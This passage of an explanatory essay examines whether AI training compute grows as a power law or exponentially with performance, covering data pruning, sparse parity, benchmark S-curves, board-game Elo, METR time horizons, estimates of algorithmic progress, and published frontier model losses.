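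This result requires a perfect ranking. Sorscher and colleagues rank examples by their distance from the boundary of a "probe" model, so the ranking is perfect only if that boundary is correct. If the boundary is off by 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. Once pruning reaches this limit, error goes back to falling as a power law.

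In experiments with image classifiers, pruning the training data made error fall faster than a power law over the range tested. Pruning worked especially well for a model pretrained on a larger image collection, which needed only 10% of CIFAR-10 to match the result of training on all of it. On ImageNet, most of the methods tested for ranking images did poorly. Even the best, including a new one that needs no labels, could discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. Discarding 20% slightly reduces the compute needed to reach a given error, but it doesn't change how that compute grows as error falls.

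However, a later paper, *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), found that pruning by score generally works badly when it keeps 30% of the data or less, and concluded that it cannot beat the power law. An exponential curve would require pruning this severe.

Even with a perfect ranking, error falls exponentially only with the number of examples kept. A subset cannot contain more information than its pool, so in the perceptron model the pool still has to grow at least in proportion to 1/error, and the developer has to score every example in it. Scoring an example once takes much less compute than training on it many times, so the saving could be large, but total compute would still grow at least polynomially in 1/error.

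### Problems with no partial progress

The 500 puzzles that Michaud and colleagues used are sparse parity problems. Each input has n random bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones among k of them is odd or even. The learner has to find which k bits matter. When k is 3, finding two of the relevant bits doesn't help, because the third flips the answer half the time.

In principle, a learner needs very few examples to identify the right bits. There are 161,700 ways to choose 3 bits out of 100, and each example rules out about half of the remaining choices, so about 20 examples are enough. The difficulty is computational. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) considers learners that rely on noisy averages over the data, as gradient-based training roughly does. To find k bits out of n, such a learner needs at least on the order of n^k queries. With 100 bits, that is a million for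 k = 3 and 10^20 for k = 10.

Neural networks can come close to this limit. Kou, Gu and colleagues proved in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) that a two-layer network trained with a variant of gradient descent needs about n^(k−1) examples and a number of neurons that grows exponentially with k, the number of relevant bits. Each neuron takes all n bits of every example as input, so training compute is about n^k times a factor exponential in k. Compute therefore grows polynomially with n if k is fixed, but exponentially with k if n is fixed.

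The lower bound does not apply to every method. Gaussian elimination, the standard way of solving simultaneous linear equations, finds the relevant bits in polynomial time if all the labels are correct. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* reports that researchers believed any method would need a running time of n to a power proportional to k if even a small share of the labels were wrong.

The shape of the curve depends on whether the remaining problems are mainly rarer or mainly harder. Suppose a benchmark contains ten equally large groups of parity problems on 100 bits, with k running from 1 to 10. A model that guesses has an error rate of 50%, and solving each group lowers it by five percentage points. Each group takes at least 100 times the compute of the one before, so compute would grow exponentially with accuracy. In the experiment by Michaud and colleagues, all the puzzles had k =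 3 and differed only in how common they were, so the average loss followed a power law.

### What theory fixes, and what it leaves open

When training examples are chosen at random, several assumptions lead to a power law in excess loss: a smooth function on low-dimensional data, skills whose frequencies follow a power law, a power-law spectrum, or a softmax learning peaked probabilities. The theories predict different exponents, which the table compares with the two Chinchilla fits.

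| Explanation or fit | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data | Power of 1/excess loss for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation in d dimensions | 4/d | 4/d | d/2 |
| Skills with frequency k^(−(a+1)) | a | a/(a+1) | 1 + 2/a |
| Softmax, width and depth | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6 |
| Chinchilla, published fit | 0.34 | 0.28 | 6.5 |
| Chinchilla, Epoch AI's fit | 0.348 | 0.366 | 5.6 |

The interpolation and skills explanations each have a free number, d or a, that can be adjusted to match one measured exponent, so comparing the exponents for parameters and data is a better test. The skills model requires a smaller exponent for data than for parameters. If a is 0.34, it predicts 0.25 for data, close to the published 0.28. In Epoch AI's corrected fit, the two exponents are nearly equal, which favours the other two explanations. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that the skills model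 usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes a variant in which the network starts learning each skill when it finishes an earlier one, which makes the exponents equal.

The choice between theories can therefore depend on how carefully someone fitted the same training runs. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) described the causes of scaling laws as poorly understood. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argued that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, but still listed predicting scaling laws among its open problems.

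## Does the answer depend on how performance is measured?

In the Chinchilla fits, training compute grows as roughly the sixth power of 1/excess loss, which is polynomial. The same curve is exponential if performance is measured by the number of times the excess loss has been halved. Both descriptions are correct, so the choice of scale needs its own justification.

### One curve, two names

Suppose compute follows a power law, C = k(1/e)^a, where e is the error and k and a are constants. Let h be the number of times a model has halved its error, starting from 100%, so that e = 2^(−h). Then 1/e equals 2^h, and

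C = k × (2^h)^a = k × (2^a)^h

Each extra halving multiplies compute by the same factor, 2^a, so compute is exponential in the score h. Conversely, if C = k exp(bs) for some score s, then the same curve is a power law in q = exp(s), with C = k × q^b.

If compute grows as the sixth power of 1/error (a = 6), it also grows 64-fold each time the error halves. These are two descriptions of the same curve, so no data could distinguish between them. Under both, going from 10% error to 5% takes 64 times the compute, and going from 5% to 2.5% takes another 64 times. Thompson and colleagues faced a different choice with their benchmark records, one that better data could settle, because their candidate curves implied different amounts of compute for the same target.

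Computer science has the same ambiguity. The simplest way to factor a number N is to try every divisor up to its square root, which takes about √N steps. That is polynomial in N. But a number with d digits is about 10^d, so the method takes about 10^(d/2) steps, which is exponential in d. By convention, computer scientists measure the size of the input in digits, so they call the method exponential. Deep learning has no similar convention for measuring performance.

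### Near a perfect score

The terms "exponential" and "power law" can even mislead readers about which curve is steeper. In the earlier example of an invented image classifier, training compute that grows exponentially with accuracy stays finite at zero error, while compute that follows a power law in 1/error becomes infinite.

The two fits that Thompson and colleagues made to their 51 ImageNet models in 2020 show the same thing with real data. The exponential one is

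error = 0.31 − 0.06 × log₁₀(C)

where C is operations per pass as a multiple of AlexNet's. The error reaches zero when log₁₀(C) is 0.31/0.06, or about 5.2, which is roughly 150,000 times AlexNet. At that point the ninth-power fit still has an error of 8.3%. To reach 1% error, the exponential takes 100,000 times AlexNet's operations and the polynomial about 35 trillion times.

The polynomial is steeper than the exponential when the error e is below a/b. Under the exponential, each additional percentage point of accuracy multiplies compute by exp(b), with b in units per percentage point. Under the polynomial, it multiplies compute by about exp(a/e), which grows without limit as e shrinks. For the ImageNet fits, a is 9.1 and b is 0.38, so the polynomial is steeper below an error of about 24%. Going from 5% to 4% error takes 7.6 times the compute under the polynomial and 1.5 times under the exponential.

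### Benchmark accuracy follows an S-curve

With enough compute the exponential fit would bring the error below zero, so a bounded score needs a curve that flattens at both ends. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that benchmark scores generally rise along an S-shape, both with the logarithm of compute and with time. They used that shape to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale:

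score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how quickly the score changes around that point. The fit uses no information about compute, but when Ho and colleagues plotted capability against the logarithm of training compute, the points lay roughly along a straight line.

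Putting the two relations together gives the cost of a benchmark score. In the logistic function, the odds of a right answer, p/(1 − p), are exp(α × (capability − difficulty)). If capability rises by κ for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, the odds grow as compute to the power ακ, and so

C ∝ (p/(1 − p))^(1/(ακ))

Ho and colleagues estimate κ at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models. At that value, compute grows as about the sixth power of the odds on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The table lists compute as a multiple of the amount needed for a 50% score.

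| Score | Compute | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | – |
| 60% | 11 | 11 times |
| 70% | 160 | 14 times |
| 80% | 4,100 | 25 times |
| 90% | 530,000 | 130 times |
| 95% | 47 million | 89 times |
| 97.5% | 3.5 billion | 75 times |

Between 40% and 70% accuracy, each ten-point gain multiplies compute by a similar factor, so a researcher with data only from that range would find that compute grows exponentially with accuracy. Near 100%, the odds of a correct answer are almost equal to 1/error, and each halving of the error multiplies compute by a factor that approaches 64. A researcher with data only from this range would report that compute grows as the sixth power of 1/error.

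The sixth power here is loosely determined, since the three Llama generations separately give powers from 5 to about 8. It also depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score built on the same logistic formula, compares two tests of equal difficulty. To go from a score of 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The same 13-point gain raises its WeirdML score only from about 37% to 63%, so the same models can appear to improve quickly on one test and slowly on another.

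### Board games: a power of strength, a logarithm in Elo

Performance is easier to define cleanly in games, because a player's strength doesn't depend on a list of questions. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The networks were trained with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself with the help of a search through possible moves. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and each saved version of a network played 1,024 games against every other version trained on the same size of board.

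Between random and perfect play, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points on every board size, so Jones describes the compute required as exponential in the desired performance.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, restated the relationship between Elo rating and compute as a power law. Elo ratings assume that each player has a strength γ and beats an opponent with probability γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂). The rating is 400 × log₁₀(γ). If the rating rises by c points for each tenfold increase in compute, strength grows as compute to the power c/400. For the Hex data, that power is about 1.3.

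They then trained their own AlphaZero networks on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces on a board whose quadrants rotate. In both games, strength grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.55.

| | Hex | Connect Four and Pentago |
|---|---|---|
| Strength as a power of compute | 1.3 | 0.55 |
| Compute as a power of strength | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Compute for 400 more Elo points | about 6 times | about 66 times |

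In Hex, compute grows more slowly than playing strength, but in the same data it grows exponentially with Elo rating. Neumann and Gros could not explain the gap between their exponent and Jones's, but they suggest it may come from the choice of games, or from Jones making the networks both deeper and wider while they changed only the width.

In Jones's summary, a player with twice the compute wins about two-thirds of the time. He compares this to a contest in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. That contest corresponds to a power of exactly 1, so it slightly understates the advantage he measured.

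Both studies also found that Elo rose linearly with the log of compute until the networks approached perfect play, then levelled off. Training a perfect player on a 9 × 9 Hex board took a little under three hours on one consumer graphics card. Jones found no such ceiling on the compute needed for harder problems, since each extra row and column multiplied the compute for perfect play by seven. That growth is exponential if board size is measured by the length of the side, but slower than exponential if it is measured by the number of cells, which is the square of the side.

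### Capability index and time horizon

Language models have no equivalent of a perfect player to aim for, and two rival scales of their performance have become popular. These are Epoch AI's index and the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

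Over recent years the capability of the best models has risen by roughly equal steps per year, though faster since 2024, while the time horizon has risen by roughly equal factors. Ho and colleagues found that one scale is close to the logarithm of the other:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

This formula explains 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. Combined with the Llama estimate, it shows how much one model family would gain from more compute with the same training recipe.

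| Training compute | Gain in capability units | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 times | 0.39 | 4 times |
| 100 times | 0.77 | 17 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.16 | 72 times |

Compute is exponential in the middle column and grows as about the 1.6th power of the last one. (For scale, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one capability unit apart.)

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived a power law in another way. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by a factor for the quality of the algorithms. The growth rate of the horizon then equals the growth rate of this product times the slope of the horizon against the product on a log-log plot. The horizon and compute have each grown at a steady rate, and in their model algorithms also improve at a steady rate, because the experiments that drive their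 progress use compute. The slope must therefore be constant, which makes the relationship a power law.

In a check on models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the horizon grew as compute to the power 0.45, so doubling it took about 4.6 times the compute. A single slope fitted all the families and benchmarks well across four orders of magnitude. But the points levelled off somewhat at the top, and a curve that allowed for this fitted slightly better. If the levelling off is real, compute grows faster than any fixed power of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues consider their evidence consistent with a power law but not decisive, since it comes from only two scale-ups.

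Across OpenAI's successive models, by contrast, the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate as the company's total research compute. The relationship looks close to proportional because that total also includes the compute used for experiments that improved the algorithms.

### Is any scale privileged?

The answer depends partly on which claims each scale supports. In the formula by Ho and colleagues, capability has no natural zero or unit. Predicted scores stay the same if the same number is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are multiplied by a positive number and the slopes are divided by it. Ho and colleagues set the zero and unit by choosing a reference benchmark. Epoch AI sets them for the index by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

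Elo and the ECI have arbitrary zero points. If training compute grows exponentially with a score, the relationship remains exponential when the scale is shifted or rescaled, and only the constants change. A power law generally loses its form when the zero point moves, so only an exponential has a clear meaning on these scales, regardless of how the models behave. Error rates and minutes have a true zero, so researchers can meaningfully test for either relationship.

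The logistic formula is itself a choice. If every capability and difficulty is replaced by its exponential, c and d, the odds of a right answer become (c/d)^α and every predicted score stays the same. The new index would grow by equal factors each year, as Neumann and Gros's playing strength does where Elo grows by equal steps. Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that a 10-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on it. The benchmark data can't establish that, because the exponentiated index fits them just as well. Epoch AI does warn that other measures, such as the time horizon, need not be linear in the index. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

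Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further, arguing that no good scale of AI capability exists. One degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but nobody has a unit of capability for which one more always means the same improvement. On this view, claims that progress is exponential or has hit a wall treat numbers as measuring amounts of capability when they don't. If Lewis is right, a curve of training compute against performance applies only to the test used, not to capability in general.

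The time horizon is the best candidate for an exception, because minutes of human work mean something outside the benchmark, but it also has weaknesses. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. A power law fitted to the range between 2 and 30 minutes would underestimate the compute needed for longer horizons.

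The level of the horizon is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human completion times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor changes the constant in a power law relating compute to horizon, but not the exponent. Errors that grow with task length could change the exponent, and ErnestScribbler could not test for one of these, which would arise if stronger people attempted the harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that horizons are also becoming harder to measure.

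A commenter on the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* raises the more basic objection that it seems circular to choose the logarithm of task length as the natural scale of competence and then discover that competence grows linearly. This is a fair objection to treating the straight line as proof that capability itself grows steadily. It does not affect the narrower finding that the horizon in minutes has kept doubling, because that could have turned out false whatever scale was used to plot it.

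METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), points out that a system able to do tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon without being infinitely capable. If a finite amount of compute could train such a system, the power law would have to break down before that point. One of the measure's authors, writing for METR (2026), also cautions that the horizon refers to an amount of human labour, not to how long an AI can work independently.

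### What the improvement is worth

No scale of performance settles the question, so much of the debate is now about what the performance is worth. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord makes the pessimistic case. He starts from a chart that OpenAI published with o1, a 2024 model trained to reason at length before answering. Accuracy on a mathematics competition for strong high-school students rises in a straight line as compute grows on a logarithmic axis, so equal gains in accuracy need exponentially more compute. Ord argues that in computer science, such growth in compute usually marks a problem as intractable and is typical of brute-force methods that try every possibility.

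He answers those who prefer a power law by pointing out that computer scientists rarely meet a polynomial with an exponent above 3. The 2020 scaling law for loss has an exponent of 20, so halving the loss takes a million times as much compute. He also makes a comparison that doesn't depend on the choice of scale. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 took about 4 × 10^21, 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so each visible improvement took about 70 times as much compute as the one before.

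The analogy with intractable problems is the weak part of this case. A bounded exam score follows an S-curve with a straight middle section under many compute curves, including the sixth power in the table above. Total loss includes a floor that no model can remove, and subtracting it lowers the exponent from 20 to about 6. In Hex, compute grows exponentially with the usual rating, yet perfect play still takes little compute. The 70-fold figures are harder to dismiss, because changing the performance scale doesn't reduce the compute required. They show that compute yields less and less visible improvement per operation, at least as users perceived it between those three models.

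Ord grants that this does not necessarily make scaling a bad investment. He suggests that early enthusiasts were impressed because a large company could still afford costs thousands of times higher, and because a system that could do much of the world's work would repay those costs. He accepts that the practical effects of AI may scale far better than the technical measures do.

Sam Altman's *Three Observations*, published a month later, claims that this possibility is real. Its premises are that intelligence is roughly the logarithm of resources and that value rises faster than exponentially with intelligence. The post concludes, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

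Exponential growth in value is not enough to support the conclusion. Suppose each tenfold increase in resources R adds one unit of intelligence, and each unit multiplies value by v. Value then grows as R to the power log₁₀(v). If v is 5, value grows as R^0.7, and each extra dollar returns less than the one before, so investment should stop at some finite level. If v is 10, value grows in proportion to resources. Each extra dollar returns more than the last only if v is above 10. If value grows faster than exponentially, v rises with each unit, but it could rise towards 8 and never reach 10.

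Intelligence cancels out of this calculation, so Altman's two claims together amount to one claim about how value depends on resources. Calling the logarithm of resources "intelligence" adds no evidence for that combined claim. A defender can answer that the logarithm is more than a definition, because Ho and colleagues used no compute data to build their capability scale, and it still came out linear in log compute. That result supports Altman's first claim, within the limits of their scale, but it doesn't support his claim about value.

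The time horizon allows a rough test of whether value grows faster than training compute. With a fixed training recipe, where the horizon grows as the 0.45 power of compute, a tenfold longer horizon takes about 160 times the compute, so value would have to grow faster than the 2.2 power of the horizon. With algorithms improving as they did at OpenAI, value would need to grow only a little faster than the horizon itself. That condition is much easier to meet, since one reliable week-long task may well be worth more than the same hours of five-minute tasks.

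However, longer horizons on a benchmark may not carry over to paid work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from the ECI with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant gap would not affect the growth of value, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted. If that continues, compute will rise as a steeper power of useful task length than of benchmark task length.

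Altman's claim is also about value to society, but companies pay for the training. According to the same post, the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. Most of the value of an older model therefore goes to its users, and its developer has perhaps a year or two to recover the cost. Value to society could grow faster than compute for a long time while the companies that buy the compute lose money.

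## Do better algorithms change the shape of the curve or only shift it?

A controlled experiment holds the training method fixed, but developers keep changing their methods. Algorithmic progress is the reduction over time in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the factor by which better algorithms have reduced the compute needed since a reference date. If methods have become three times as efficient since 2024, a run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP relative to 2024.

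### Measuring the savings

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to add the calendar year to a regression of performance on compute. If the logarithm of the error falls by c for each unit of log compute and by g each year, then a year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying compute by exp(g/c). Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years were equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute on ImageNet, or about a 2.2-fold increase per year. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) also adds a year term, and finds that effective compute doubled about every nine months, with a 95% interval from under four months to more than two years.

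For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from the Chinchilla formula and let the same parameters and text count for more each year:

L = A/(N e^(uT))^α + B/(D e^(vT))^β

Here T is the number of years since a reference date, and u and v are the yearly growth rates of effective model size and effective data. Effective compute grows at the rate u + v. They left out the irreducible loss, which they could not estimate precisely from their data.

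Ho and colleagues fitted variants of this formula to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's loss on standard test texts. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The published version gave a wider 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, so the compute needed could fall by a factor of anywhere from 1.5 to 64 in a year.

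Even this interval assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out that developers with large datasets may have better or worse algorithms than the rest, which would distort the estimated benefit of data. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed suggest that the regression underestimates this benefit and so overstates progress about ninefold. With that correction, compute requirements would halve roughly every six years.

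### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer estimates mostly use benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measures the gain from compute alone within the Llama families and credits the rest of the progress at the frontier to better methods. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given performance falls sixfold a year, but the figure is fourfold using Llama 2 alone and twentyfold using Llama 3.1 alone.

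Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Their regression has separate terms for compute, release period and developer. Models from late 2024 and early 2025 needed 7.5 times less compute for the same score than those from two years before, or about 3.5 times less per year between the middles of the two periods. The compute of the top-scoring model grew roughly 5,000-fold over the same time. After accounting for date and developer, the 90th-percentile model still used compute 41 times as efficiently as the 10th.

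Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece, reviews such studies and offers a best guess of tenfold a year.

| Estimate | Measure of performance | Compute saved per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on test text | 2.7-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability score from 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | MMLU-Pro | 3.5-fold | – |
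| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement covering all stages of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year and a threefold estimate based on the falling prices of open models.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Benchmark scores capture improvements in the later stages of training that loss on test text misses. Some of the savings in compute come from better data, and from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it learned from, with about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

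Comparing individual models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed for similar performance kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year.

### A sideways move or a steeper line

All these figures treat better methods as a single factor that applies at every compute budget. To see what this leaves out, suppose excess loss falls as C^(−0.15), where C is compute, which is close to the published Chinchilla fit. Halving the excess loss then takes 2^(1/0.15), or about 100, times the compute.

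A method that reaches every loss with a third of the compute shifts the line sideways on a log-log plot, but halving the loss still takes 100 times the compute. A method that raises the exponent to 0.20 makes the line steeper, so each halving takes 32 times the compute. The table compares the two methods, assuming that the steeper one has the same loss as the old method at a reference budget of 1.

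| Compute with the old method | With a threefold saving | With an exponent of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 100 | 33 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 3,300 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 330,000 | 32,000 |

Below the reference budget, the steeper method is worse than the old one. It beats the threefold saving only when the old method would need more than 81 times the reference budget.

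With either method, compute still grows as a fixed power of 1/excess loss. The power is 6.7 with the threefold saving and 5 with the steeper exponent. Data pruning might avoid the power law altogether. On a scale where performance rises with the logarithm of compute, a threefold saving adds the same number of points at every level of compute, while a steeper line reduces the factor by which compute must grow for each further point.

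These effects are hard to tell apart in historical records. Ho and colleagues also tried regressions whose exponents changed over time, and these predicted held-out models nearly as well as the version with a fixed exponent.

### Evidence for steeper lines

Controlled experiments can separate a change in the curve's shape from a shift. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small Transformers and LSTMs on the same web text. An LSTM, a leading design for language models before the Transformer, reads text one token at a time, updating a memory as it goes. They also trained a "retro" Transformer with older versions of four components. All the models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters.

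| Design | Exponent of excess loss | Compute to halve excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000 times |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | about 2,400 times |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700 times |

These exponents are well below Chinchilla's, but the modern Transformer's is close to what Porian and colleagues measured when they split text into tokens the same way. The gap between the designs matters more here. At an excess loss of 3.4, the modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and at 2.5 it needed 29 times less. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the saving by about 2.4.

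The changes made to Transformers since 2017 barely altered the exponent. Together they reduced training compute by a factor of only 1.33, though they had seemed to reduce it by a combined factor of 3.55 when tested one at a time. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that these single swaps exaggerate each part's contribution because a modern design works badly with one old part.

A better split between parameters and text also saves more compute at larger budgets. Under the 2020 advice, training text grows so slowly with compute C that the data term in the published Chinchilla formula falls only as C^(−0.076), about half as fast as excess loss under the balanced split. By the formula Gundlach and colleagues derive, rebalancing saves a factor of 3.7 in compute at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about 18 at 10^24.

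They then extrapolated all the gains to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical training budget for notable models in 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, rebalancing by 3.7, and the remaining improvements by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The first two gains depend on scale, and they account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10^16 FLOP, the total might be only about 20.

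The total is uncertain because the LSTM experiments stopped more than four orders of magnitude short of that budget. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals ranging from 485 to 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that more careful tuning of large LSTMs could narrow the gap.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) tested newer methods at larger scale in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. Their best recipe starts with a shallower network and deepens it between half and four-fifths of the way through training by copying the middle layers and stacking the copies. It also rescales the signal between groups of layers and adds back the output of the early ones. They suggest that a network needs its full depth only late in training, and that deep networks otherwise waste a growing share of their compute.

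The compute saving over a standard Transformer grew from 1.30 times at 10^18 FLOP to 1.55 times at 10^20. A run with eight times the biggest budget in the fit reached a slightly lower loss than predicted. By contrast, Muon, a newer rule for updating the weights, improves efficiency by about 40% at every scale.

This is good evidence that design can change the exponent, since Chen and colleagues tuned each design separately. But the change is small. The measured savings imply an exponent about 4% higher, so a halving would take about 85 times as much compute instead of 100 times. They project a saving of 2.7 times at 10^25 FLOP, but that extrapolates the fitted curves far beyond the runs.

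Other gains may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold saving from mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parts for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that estimate sevenfold and twentyfold savings at particular compute budgets, with larger savings at larger budgets. It also cites a study in which filtering the training data helps small runs but hurts large enough ones.

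### Why a single multiplier can mislead

If the compute a method saves depends on the training budget, no single number describes how much better the method is. Estimates for the Transformer vary widely. Ho and colleagues estimate a saving of 7.2 times, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives 10 to 50 times at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 77 times at 2017 budgets.

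The choice of baseline can make algorithms appear to improve when nobody has invented anything. Suppose developers train the same mixture-of-experts Transformer design on more compute every year. Its compute saving over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year because the two curves keep diverging, but its saving over an ordinary Transformer does not grow if we assume it is a constant twofold. Some of the progress in long historical estimates therefore comes from using an old invention at larger scale. Multiplying that progress by the growth in compute gives a fair estimate of effective compute for developers who scaled up as the field did, but not for a developer whose budget stayed the same.

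In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to show how to remove the effect. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would need 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the new algorithms appear 3.3 times as efficient. The company could instead train a model with the 2026 algorithms on only 10^25 FLOP. If the old algorithms need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the new algorithms are 2.5 times as efficient at constant compute.

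Davidson asks whether AI systems that speed up research could keep finding savings without more compute. He guesses that companies compare their methods over short periods, during which compute grows little, so their estimates have only a small bias. Estimates with a decade-old baseline need a much larger correction.

### Does finding better algorithms take more compute?

Researchers may need large runs to recognise a method that is better only at scale. In the table above, the method with the steeper curve performs worse than the old one in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use. Conversely, Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, described many ideas that succeed in small tests but fail in large ones.

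*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The compute required doubled each year among the innovations that used significant resources. Half of the 36 would still have been possible under a cap of either GPT-2's training compute or eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that such caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

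That count gives every innovation equal weight, but a few provide most of the reduction in compute, so the half that fits under a cap could account for much less than half of the gain. However, an innovation with a large gain can take little compute to discover. The original Transformer used less than a hundredth of GPT-2's training compute. Most of the architecture's advantage over the LSTM appeared later, when developers trained Transformers with far more compute.

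## What do the loss and cost figures of frontier models add?

Experiments on small models can separate the effects of better algorithms from those of extra compute. For the largest commercial models, outsiders had almost no loss figures until late 2026, because developers guarded them closely. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. He wrote that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stood, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. Kaplan replied on 4 December with the same kind of curve for Anthropic. Both companies plotted loss against date and left out compute.

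### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of its own code that it had held out of training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives rounded values for the two oldest models in the table, and 机器之心 gives the others.

| Model | Date | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
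| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.1 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.1 |

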